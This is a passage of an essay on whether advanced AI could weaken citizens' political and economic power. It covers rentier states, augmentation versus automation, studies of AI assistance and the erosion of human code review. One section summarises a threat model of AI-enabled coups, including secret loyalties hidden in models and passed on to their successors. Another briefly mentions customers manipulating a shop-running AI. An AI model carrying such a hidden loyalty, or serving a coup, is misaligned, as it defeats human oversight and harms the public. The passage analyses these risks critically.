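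Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They compare this with Norway, which gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, the Democratic Republic of Congo, which gets about a third from mining, and Saudi Arabia, which gets 75 per cent from oil. They say the curse is taking hold when other countries' budgets look like these. But the share of revenue is a poor guide to how a government treats its people. Norway is among the best places in the world to live and Congo is among the poorest, though they depend on resources to about the same degree.

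*Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) names Botswana, along with Norway, as a success. Botswana is a useful second case because it was one of the poorest countries in the world when it became independent in 1966, shortly before prospectors found its large diamond deposits. It has held regular elections since independence, and one party won them all until 2024, when it lost and left office. So a country that was poor before it found a valuable resource can stay democratic afterward, though diamonds may work differently from oil.

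Neither country shows what would happen if a state no longer needed workers at all. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large income from a resource, but most Norwegian adults have jobs, and the state still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil.

Some dictators have also looked after people whose taxes they did not need. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and both rulers had held power since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths in childhood fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 per thousand to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that threats of revolt pushed most Gulf monarchies, and Oman especially, into building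 welfare states. If they are right, Omanis benefited from being able to threaten their ruler, even though he did not need their taxes.

### Where AI differs from oil

Ross cites a standard definition of the rentier state, in which foreigners pay the rents, the money goes directly to the state, and only a few people produce it. AI fits the last part much better than the rest. Private companies own most AI systems and sell their services at home as well as abroad. To get the money, a government has to tax these companies, which can hire lawyers, fund politicians and threaten to leave. A data centre is expensive to move, but a company can build the next one in another country, which nobody can do with an oil field. Drago and Laine add that a state that taxed AI to pay everyone an income might fall behind states that didn't.

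Some early readers of the essay objected to the comparison. An oil field is a fixed deposit that keeps most of its value whatever its owner does. An AI company has rivals who are always trying to build something better or cheaper, so it has to keep investing and can't just collect rent. Competition might also pass most of the gains on to customers, as Goldstein and Salib expect, and a government then couldn't live on taxing AI companies' profits.

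This objection weakens step 2 of the argument, because competition would make AI a less convenient source of money for a small group, but competition would not restore demand for human work. Restrepo's model assumes fully competitive markets, and labour's share of income still falls towards zero. The income would go to whoever owned the computers, land and power stations. Whether competition among AI companies left power widely spread would depend on whether millions of people owned these assets or only a few thousand. Companies that must reinvest everything to survive may also be even less inclined to spend money on people who contribute nothing than owners who live comfortably off their assets would be.

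Drago and Laine think the AI version of the curse would be stronger than the original. Oil runs out, or the world stops buying it, and rulers who foresee this have a reason to educate their people. They link Saudi Arabia's efforts to diversify its economy to its attempts to reform its treatment of women. AI doesn't run out, and it keeps improving. An oil state also needs some people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, and AI might replace all of those people.

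Rich democracies have an advantage over most oil states because their people already have a lot to lose. Many of the countries where oil wealth did little for the public were poor and badly governed before they found oil, so their rulers could neglect people just by not building schools. A rich democracy that closed thousands of schools would face parents who remembered having them and could still vote and protest.

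### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

A ruler who ignores votes and protests still needs other people to enforce his decisions. Soldiers have to fire, police have to arrest people and officials have to sign papers. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but members of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. This check often fails. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese government imprisoned him and used officers who obeyed.

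The number of people involved makes a difference. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 100 officers, and each independently has a one in twenty chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 per cent. With ten officers it is about 60 per cent. Real officers watch one another, so their choices are not independent, and a plotter can replace the ones who refuse, as the Chinese government did. But a plan that depends on many people is harder to keep secret and easier to stop.

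Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check. They describe three ways in which it might happen:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. He would then no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse.
- Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden until after an army or a government had come to rely on them. If those models helped to build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.
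- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into computers, with far more skilled labour than any earlier conspirators had.

If one copy of an AI model obeys an illegal order, a million copies given the same order will probably obey it too, because they would not decide independently. This uniformity could also protect people, since a model that reliably refused to help with a coup would refuse everywhere at once. The rules that govern AI should therefore cover who gets to set and check such refusals.

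This gives Drago and Laine the explanation they need for step 5. In selectorate theory, soldiers belong to the winning coalition when a ruler depends on them. If machines replace them, a ruler who needed 50 supporters may need only 5, and the result in the table changes from schools to private favours. Drago and Laine expect AI to help governments detect nearly every threat in advance and cheap autonomous drones to defeat armed uprisings. They therefore doubt that other autocracies would follow Oman. They add that even a ruler who gave in to a revolt could return to repression later.

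The Intelligence Curse also cites research on ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it from chariots, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and power and wealth then became less concentrated. AI weapons could either spread power or concentrate it. Cheap drones have helped Ukraine to hold off a larger army, which suggests that AI weapons could spread power as iron did. But if the outcome of a war depends on who has the largest data centres and the most drone factories, they will concentrate power as bronze did.

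Practical obstacles limit the danger of a coup. Before a ruler can do without human soldiers, someone has to build the machines, give them control of weapons and dismiss the soldiers who used them. Generals, legislators and engineers could object at each stage, while they still had the means. Machines also break down, and until robots can repair them, a ruler will need technicians, who might refuse to help. But a government could replace soldiers gradually and for good reasons, such as keeping them out of danger. By the time anyone gave an illegal order, there might be few people left to refuse it.

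### Votes without work

Many people already have political power without doing paid work. Fewer than half of all Americans have a job, counting children and the retired. Pensioners cost most rich states more than they pay in tax, yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. In 2020 many governments shut down much of their economies mainly to protect people past working age, which would be hard to explain if states cared only about their return on investment.

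A defender of the intelligence curse argument can answer that pensioners have allies. Workers support pensions because they love their parents and expect to grow old themselves, and a government that cut pensions to nothing would face strikes as well as lost votes. Nobody could strike if nobody worked, but pensioners rely mostly on the vote, and the whole population would then be voters with the same interest in keeping their income. The example of pensioners shows that people don't lose their political power simply by giving up work, though it can't show whether elections would survive if everyone did.

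People can also be needed and still have little power. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work and cannot vote, while the governments give citizens generous benefits and comfortable public jobs. The foreigners have little bargaining power because their employers can send them home and hire others. So the link between being needed and having a say is weaker than step 5 suggests, in both directions. Still, the citizens' comfort depends on monarchs whom they can't vote out, and people in a democracy would hope to keep more power than that.

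Laws and habits may protect rights after the original reason for them has gone. Some economists think that the rich first extended the vote because they feared revolution. If so, the vote has outlasted that fear in many countries, and hardly anyone in Sweden or Canada now defends elections as a way to prevent an uprising. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions are slow to change, but they think material incentives prevail in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that farming led almost every society towards hierarchy, while in the industrial era states with educated workers and free markets did better. They add that states can't choose their institutions freely, because a state that becomes less competitive than its rivals may not survive.

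The changes Morris describes took centuries or millennia, so a democracy could last a very long time after people's work stops mattering, but it could also decay. Venezuela was an oil-rich democracy for about four decades from 1958, and then elected leaders who dismantled it. Its collapse had many causes, and oil had not prevented democracy from working during those decades. The main weakness of relying on habit is that constitutions need people to carry them out. A judge's order to release a prisoner depends on a jailer who thinks he ought to obey judges. If a machine runs the prison, whoever controls the machine decides whether to carry out the order.

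Citizens might also keep their power by owning part of the machines. People who live on dividends can pay for lawyers, newspapers and election campaigns without having a job, as rich families have long done. At a 3 per cent annual return, the $300,000 per person in Norway's public fund would provide each Norwegian with $9,000 a year. The government spends this money through its budget instead of paying it out directly, but shared ownership could support people quite well if AI made the assets far more valuable. If the economy grew tenfold, paying people the equivalent of their old wages would also take a much smaller share of total income.

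But ownership depends on the state respecting it. Andersen and Ross describe how almost every oil-exporting country in the developing world seized the assets of foreign oil companies, mostly between the 1960s and the late 1970s. Those companies were among the largest in the world, and powerful governments backed them. A household with a few shares in a data centre would have a much weaker claim against a government that did not need its taxes or its vote. The household's best protection would be that millions of others owned shares too, and could still remove the government before it tried to seize the shares.

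## What does it mean for AI to augment people?

People who own little and whom nobody needs would depend on whoever controls the machines. In their sixth premise, the critics grant that firms and governments could avoid this by using AI to augment people, but predict that firms and governments will mostly use it to replace people. To judge that prediction, we need to know what counts as augmentation. The word can mean that a person can do more with the machine, or that the person's work is worth more because of it, and a tool can do one without the other.

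### Licklider's partner and Engelbart's clerk

In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of what he did while he was supposedly thinking. He spent about 85 per cent of the time getting ready to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and telling an assistant how to plot more. Once he spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then a few seconds seeing what they showed. He was embarrassed to find that he often chose problems by how much clerical work they would take.

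*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) proposed giving clerical work to a computer fast enough to take part in the thinking. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results. They would also handle rare situations that no programmer had foreseen. The computer would search, calculate and test hypotheses against data. It could suggest a course of action, but it would have "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognising what was relevant.

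Licklider distinguished this partnership from systems whose designers had tried to automate everything and kept people only for what they couldn't automate. He wrote that the people in such systems "are there more to help than to be helped." A warehouse worker who follows a program's directions from shelf to shelf has this kind of job.

His case for augmentation applied only to an interim period, because he conceded that machines alone would eventually do most thinking. He cited an Air Force study group that expected them to do much of the military's thinking by about 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

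The engineer Douglas Engelbart was more ambitious. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their needs, and solve it. He imagined an architect working at a screen three feet across, with a computer he called the "clerk". The architect enters walls and floors, and the clerk redraws the building. The clerk calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

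Engelbart thought people already owed most of their abilities to tools, language, methods and training, so a better computer would achieve little unless the rest changed with it. He singled out what he called the executive capability, deciding which process to use and when, though he gave no fixed list of jobs for the machine. Someone writing a memo, for example, has to plan, compose, type and distribute it, but also decide when to stop planning and start composing. The architect in Engelbart's example keeps that role, whereas an AI agent, which receives a goal and chooses its own steps, takes over much of it.

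In each of these examples, someone also loses out, because the machine that augments one person automates another's work. Licklider had an assistant who plotted his graphs, and architects in 1962 employed draughtsmen to draw the views that Engelbart's clerk would produce.

### What happens to pay

Economists have a test for whether workers as a group come out ahead. If s is the labour share, Y the economy's output and L the total hours worked, the average hourly wage is

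w = sY / L.

If automation cuts the labour share from 60 to 40 per cent and hours stay the same, the new wage divided by the old one is

(0.40 / 0.60) × (new output / old output).

The first fraction is two thirds, so wages fall unless output rises by at least half. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year takes about twenty years to grow that much, and its workers would earn no more at the end of that time than at the start.

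Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attribute such changes to three effects. Machines displace people from some tasks, which lowers labour's share. They also make production cheaper, which raises output and the demand for whatever people still do. And technology can create new tasks for people, which raises labour's share again. Suppose output starts at 100 and displacement cuts the share from 60 to 40 per cent. If higher productivity raises output to 120, workers earn 48 instead of 60. If new tasks then raise the share to 50 per cent, they earn 60 again.

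A mediocre machine can be worse for workers than a brilliant one. Suppose firms pay 20 of that original 60 for work a machine can do for 19. They will switch, and many people will lose their jobs, but the economy saves only 1. A machine that did the same work for 2 would free 18 to spend on other things, and people would be employed to make some of them. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the mediocre kind "so-so" technology, and self-service checkouts are a familiar example.

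*Automation and New Tasks* (2019) estimates that displacement reduced American demand for labour by about 0.5 per cent a year between 1947 and 1987, and that new tasks raised it by almost exactly as much. It estimates that from 1987 to 2017 displacement reduced demand by 0.7 per cent a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.35 per cent. The paper infers these figures from changes in each industry's labour share rather than counting tasks directly, so other causes of a falling share could have affected the result.

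Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who studied young workers' payroll records, thinks AI researchers have been pursuing the wrong goal. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether it could pass for a human in conversation, and *The Turing Trap* (2022) recounts that thousands of researchers and businesspeople have since made matching human intelligence a goal. Brynjolfsson argues that people lose bargaining power when machines copy them but remain indispensable when machines do what people can't. Yet businesses have strong reasons to prefer machines that copy people, because employers can easily work out what they would save on wages, and American tax law favors spending on machines over spending on staff. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because people who lose their bargaining power also lose the means to change the situation.

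He supports this with a thought experiment about Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth. If Daedalus had built robots that did every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had unlimited pots, tunics and carts, and endless leisure, but no antibiotics or aeroplanes. Most of what makes modern people rich has been invented since then. This is a good argument for inventing new things, but it doesn't show that people have to do the inventing, since antibiotics would have saved just as many Greeks if the robots had invented them.

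### One tool, two workers

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) apply the economic test to particular tools. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. One of the three AI tools they imagine for aircraft mechanics uses a camera and headset to guide an untrained person through each repair. Another analyses a trained mechanic's data and photographs, recommends tests, fills in forms and sets practice problems.

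Both tools let their users do more, especially the headset, which lets a teenager service an airliner. But the headset also makes the certified mechanic's training nearly worthless, and the teenager won't earn $79,000 for work that any other teenager could do.

Even the mechanic's assistant could eliminate jobs. If it makes each mechanic 25 per cent faster and airlines need the same amount of maintenance, about 129,000 mechanics can do the work of 161,000. If cheaper maintenance leads to more flights, airlines may keep them all. The outcome depends on how many people want to fly, so mechanics can't predict it from the tool itself.

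For reasons like this, Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that only technology that creates new tasks is unambiguously good for workers. They regard tools that spread expertise to less skilled people as mixed. The economist Joshua Gans objects in *wtf is pro worker ai* that education also spreads expertise. People who could read were well paid when few others could, and mass schooling ended their advantage, but nobody calls schools anti-worker. He also finds a tension in the definition, because expertise earns more when it is scarce, and a tool that expands many workers' abilities makes it less scarce.

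Gans is right that protecting scarcity is a poor goal. A society of readers is better off than one with a few prosperous scribes. But literacy gave people an ability they could take to any employer, whereas the teenager with the headset loses his ability when he hands the headset back. People's bargaining power therefore depends partly on what they can still do without the tool, which researchers can measure.

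### What AI assistance has done so far

The largest gains usually go to beginners. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gradually introduced software that suggested replies. Agents with access resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Newer and weaker agents became both faster and better, while the best ones became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The software had learned which replies to suggest partly from the best agents' conversations, so their skill helped the other agents improve.

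Cui, Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), which combined three randomised trials covering 4,867 software developers. Using a coding assistant increased completed tasks by about 26 per cent, though with a wide margin of error. Less experienced developers gained more.

AI assistance doesn't always favour weaker performers, however. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues studied 640 small business owners in Kenya and gave some of them an AI adviser. It made no difference on average. Owners who had been doing well improved by about 15 per cent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse. A suggested reply to a customer is easy to use, but business advice may help only people who can already tell good advice from bad.

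People are also poor judges of whether AI has helped them. In a 2025 METR study, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and were allowed to use AI on a random selection of the tasks. They took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits 4 per cent less. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero. METR considered both unreliable, partly because many developers would no longer submit tasks they might have to do without AI.

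Whether skills last depends heavily on how people use the tool. When the customer-support software broke down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) compared two chatbots in an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary one scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems but 17 per cent lower in a later exam without it. Students who used the same model with instructions to give teacher-designed hints scored 127 per cent higher in practice and about the same in the exam.

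Adults can lose out in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to work with an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster than those without one, and they scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write the code.

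Experienced doctors may also lose a skill they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish clinics performed without AI before and after the clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

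Most of these tools were much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the size of the gains has probably changed. The experiments also measured output, not pay. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. They found that chatbots had made workers somewhat more productive but had no significant effect on their earnings or hours.

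### Building machines into institutions

Glen Weyl, who co-wrote *How AI Fails Us*, sees augmentation in political terms. In a talk at Harvard on 19 November 2025, reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures that can do things no individual can. He wants engineers to build AI into these systems instead of treating it as a separate mind. He argued that a machine apart from people is dangerous because it lacks the feedback that would keep it stable, and less useful because it has no place in how people work.

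Weyl's main example was Kaizen, the Japanese method of continuous improvement in factories. Managers told workers how their own step fitted into the whole process, and the workers then found ways to improve it. Nobody can teach every worker everything about making a car, so managers had to guess which information would be most useful. AI could plausibly make much better guesses and tailor them to each worker. He also praised Polis, software that Taiwan's government has used to find agreement between opposing groups.

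Calling a corporation a superintelligence stretches the word. A corporation can do nothing without its staff. Weyl values this dependence, but critics expect AI to remove it. People also have very different amounts of control in his examples. Citizens can dismiss their government, whereas workers in a Kaizen factory can suggest a better way to fit a door but can't stop the owners from closing the plant. An institution that already ignores its members will go on ignoring them if engineers build AI into it.

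Still, Weyl's idea would change what companies build. For example, software could help a hospital decide when to send patients home. A company that wants to replace staff would train it on old records and measure how often it makes the right decision by itself. A company following Weyl would have it show the doctor, the nurse and the pharmacist what each of them knows that the others don't. If the nurse knew that a patient lives alone up three flights of stairs, she could correct the record, and everyone would see that she had.

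The second product would do badly on most existing tests, because they measure what a machine can do alone. In *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (2025), Andreas Haupt and Brynjolfsson propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a problem together and receive a joint score. Developers compete for high scores, so a joint score would encourage them to build systems that explain themselves clearly or ask a question at the right moment, skills that earn no credit when a system is tested alone.

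Joint tests cost more, since developers have to recruit people and can't run the tests overnight. A joint score can also rise because the machine has improved so much that the person accepts every answer and contributes nothing, so testers need the machine's score alone for comparison. The Turkish experiment suggests also measuring how well the person does without the machine a month later.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) instead bases the distinction on the kind of system, and proposes giving priority to tools that increase people's autonomy over agents that act on their own. This matches Engelbart's distinction quite well, because the user of a tool still chooses each step, while a person who only gives an agent a goal has handed over much of the executive role.

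But the distinction between tools and agents is different from the distinction between augmentation and automation. The headset that tells a teenager which screw to turn is a tool in the sense that it can't act without him, yet he makes none of the decisions. A shopkeeper who has an agent build her a website can do something she could never do before, and she decides what the shop sells. The agent takes over work she didn't want to do. But if it also chose her stock and prices, somebody else's software would be running her shop.

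### Can anyone steer invention?

Even if people agreed on what augmentation was, they might not be able to get more of it. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argued in their book *Power and Progress* (2023) that businesses choose from a "menu of technologies", and that society can push them to choose ones that help workers. The economics writer Noah Smith replied in *Book review*, on his blog Noahpinion, that there is no evidence that the menu exists. He found no case in the book of a government or a union getting a company to develop a different technology for the sake of its workers.

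Smith also doubts that anyone can tell in advance which inventions will help workers. Acemoglu and Johnson credit the telegraph with creating work but blame modern communications for sending jobs abroad. Experts predicted that AI would soon replace radiologists, but demand for radiologists boomed. Officials who had to rule on inventions that don't exist yet would be guessing. Smith would rather let companies invent what they like and then raise workers' share of the proceeds through stronger bargaining rights or wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital.

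Smith makes a similar complaint about research on industrial robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo had found that robots reduced jobs and wages in the American areas most exposed to them, but Smith lists studies from Canada, Spain and Japan in which companies that bought robots employed more people. The findings differ partly because researchers count different things. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found in *Competing with Robots* (2020) that French companies with robots did hire, but that their competitors lost more jobs than those companies added. That doesn't explain every study on Smith's list, since one found that automation helped employment across whole local labour markets.

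Defenders of steering can point to solar power, which governments subsidised for decades before it could compete on price. Acemoglu and Johnson admit that the comparison is imperfect, because a power station's emissions are much easier to measure than a program's effect on wages. A better reply is that buyers can often test a finished product instead of predicting its effects. The Turkish students used two versions of the same model, and only one harmed their learning. A school can therefore choose between a harmful version and a harmless one. Governments pay for a large part of education and health care, two areas where Acemoglu and colleagues would start, and they could require such tests before buying.

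This reply works for products but not for the overall direction of research. A ministry can test two tutoring programs, but it can't test whether a laboratory's next ten years of work will create more jobs than it destroys. Smith's position is stronger on that larger question, and his wage subsidy would have the added advantage of rewarding any inventor who managed to make workers more valuable.

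Supporters of augmentation face a harder problem as AI becomes more reliable. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be better at collaborating than at automating mainly because it is unreliable. They mention a case in which customers persuaded the AI manager of a vending machine to give away PlayStations and stock live fish. An autonomous system has to be nearly flawless, whereas an adviser only has to be useful, as a stethoscope is to a doctor. But AI advisers, unlike stethoscopes, keep getting better and could learn to do the doctor's job. As their mistakes become rarer, employers will have less reason to keep the person who catches them. The argument holds only as long as the machines need checking, which limits it to Licklider's interval.

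### Wang's call for greater agency

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that superintelligence was arriving. Two days earlier a mathematician at Anthropic had claimed to have worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Wang rejecting a "handover" of society to AI. He called for technology that gives all humans "greater agency and empowerment", and thought the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path" to achieve this.

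Meta had said much the same in a 2025 letter, reprinted in SVDaily's *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta*. In it, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help them pursue their own goals. He said others in the industry instead wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to "live on a dole of its output".

Wang did not describe the different path. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out that he did not say whether Meta was on the default path. The statistician Will Fithian, quoted in Common Dreams, complained that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it. Fithian proposed instead to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate an agreement with China.

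The next day Wang offered some evidence of Meta's good faith, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and signed an industry accord on superintelligence. Zuckerberg had called on every lab, including Meta's, to devote the vast majority of its compute to serving people and customers rather than to AI that improves itself.

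The delay presumably hurt Meta somewhat, but Wang offered it as evidence of a concern for safety, and a safe model can replace people as easily as an unsafe one. Wang also says that all of Meta's peers signed the accord, so signing it can't show that Meta is taking a different path from theirs. Zuckerberg's call is more promising because outsiders could check it if Meta published how it divides its compute and let an auditor confirm the figures. But a customer may be a company that wants to close its call centre, and Meta could keep the promise in full while devoting 90 per cent of its compute to customers like that.

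Better evidence would come from the products. Meta could publish joint tests of people using its models, including how well they did once they no longer had the model, and show that it changed a product when the results were bad. It could let users take their data and their assistant's memory to a competitor, since people have little agency if leaving is too hard. The most convincing sign would be Meta choosing to sell a tool that helped a customer's staff when an agent that replaced them would have earned more, though nothing on Wang's list commits the company to that.

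## Would competition remove people from decisions anyway?

A company could sincerely want to sell tools that help workers and still find that its customers prefer agents that replace them. Augmentation is profitable only while a person adds something to what the machine would do alone. Once the person adds nothing, an employer who keeps them pays a wage for work that is no better, and may lose business to a rival who uses only the machine. The critics' seventh premise extends this reasoning from firms to governments and armies.

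### Centaurs

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he played Veselin Topalov in a match where each man could consult a computer. Chess players came to call a person paired with a computer a centaur. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machines mattered more than the strength of the player or the computer.

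Chess programs then improved until they rarely needed such guidance. Correspondence players have days for each move and may use any program, and almost all games in recent finals of their world championship have been draws. When every player has a program that almost never makes a losing mistake, even an expert can seldom add enough to win.

Chess suits machines unusually well, because everything that matters is on the board. A doctor may know something about a patient that isn't in the records, and no amount of calculation will supply it. Centaurs, the chess teams that pair a person with a computer, show that the person can eventually stop adding anything, but they are a poor guide to how soon that would happen in medicine or law.

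### When checking makes things worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they used

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation,

with a correction for small samples. The pairs scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever partner did better alone. So AI usually helped the people, but anyone who cared only about the result should, on average, have used the better partner and left the other out.

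The average hides a split. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered the score by 0.54. One experiment they describe used the same design for several tasks, and its AI was equally accurate at two of them:

| Share of correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
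| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine, while people who are bad at it do so at the wrong times.

A little algebra shows why this gets harder as machines improve. Suppose a machine gives the right answer in a share a of cases. A person checks every answer, corrects a share c of the wrong ones and spoils a share d of the right ones. Together they are right in

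a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c

of cases, so the checker helps only if

(1 − a)c > ad.

A checker who catches half of a machine's mistakes and wrongly overrules 1 per cent of its good answers would raise accuracy from 90 per cent to 94.1 per cent. If the machine were already right 99 per cent of the time, she would lower accuracy to 98.5 per cent. Her skill is the same in both cases, but the better machine makes so few mistakes that she introduces more than she catches. She stops improving accuracy once the machine is right about 98 per cent of the time.

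This counts every mistake as equally bad. A hospital may accept a hundred needless delays to stop one lethal dose, in which case the checker is worth keeping well beyond 98 per cent. An insurer checking small claims has no such reason to keep one.

Most of the AI in those experiments was much simpler than today's. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of 420 papers, all about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Pairs scored 0.53 higher than people alone and 0.35 lower than the better partner alone. The second figure rests on only 171 of their 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human checks on their work were small.

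These results are weaker evidence against augmentation than they look. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the machine proposed a complete answer and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned each partner a different part of the job in advance. In the newer papers, pairs that divided the work did better, though the experiments differed in other ways that might explain the difference. Both analyses also leave out tasks that neither partner could do alone. A firm could therefore keep people useful by giving them separate work instead of the final decision, for as long as it can find work they do better than the machine.

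### The queue for review

In software, where AI has spread fastest, people increasingly check what machines write. A developer submits a bundle of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it joins the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

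After ten months, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share with at least one human reviewer fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an AI reviewer rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers also looked less closely. The share with a comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and about half were approved without comment.

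The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew faster than their share, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by the end of the period. At these percentages, the number that no person reviewed would have risen from about 11 to 99.

Developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes than before, and AI-authored changes were no more likely to need a quick repair. He and colleagues warn that such measures miss slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain. But a manager who saw these figures could reasonably conclude that much of the old reviewing had been unnecessary. The company had taken people out of many decisions because they could not keep up, and it had no visible reason to put them back.

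It was an unusually favourable site for AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on the tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers many projects and reports milder results. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. For pull requests with a trace of AI, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap vanished when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so it may be due more to who uses AI than to how reviewers treat AI's work. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half, whether or not the code showed traces of AI.

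People still slow the release of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Developers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, recorded 180 per cent more changes to their code, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases. The number of new apps in four large app stores rose moderately, but people did not use new apps more than before.

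Demirer and colleagues explain this by how badly code substitutes for the human work that follows it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human work. To see what that implies, suppose finished software depends equally on code, X, and on human work such as reviewing, H, and that both start at 1. Output is then

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

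If code rises to 2.8 times its starting level and human work stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26 per cent. With 2.8 times as much code, output would rise by 127 per cent if the firm also found a way to double the reviewing.

The bottleneck in code review makes reviewers valuable, but it also gives their employer a strong motive to remove it. The firm could hire more reviewers, give them better tools or let machines approve the code. Machines are the quickest to add, and the company in He and colleagues' study had started to let AI approve some changes by the time the study ended.

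### What the laboratories report

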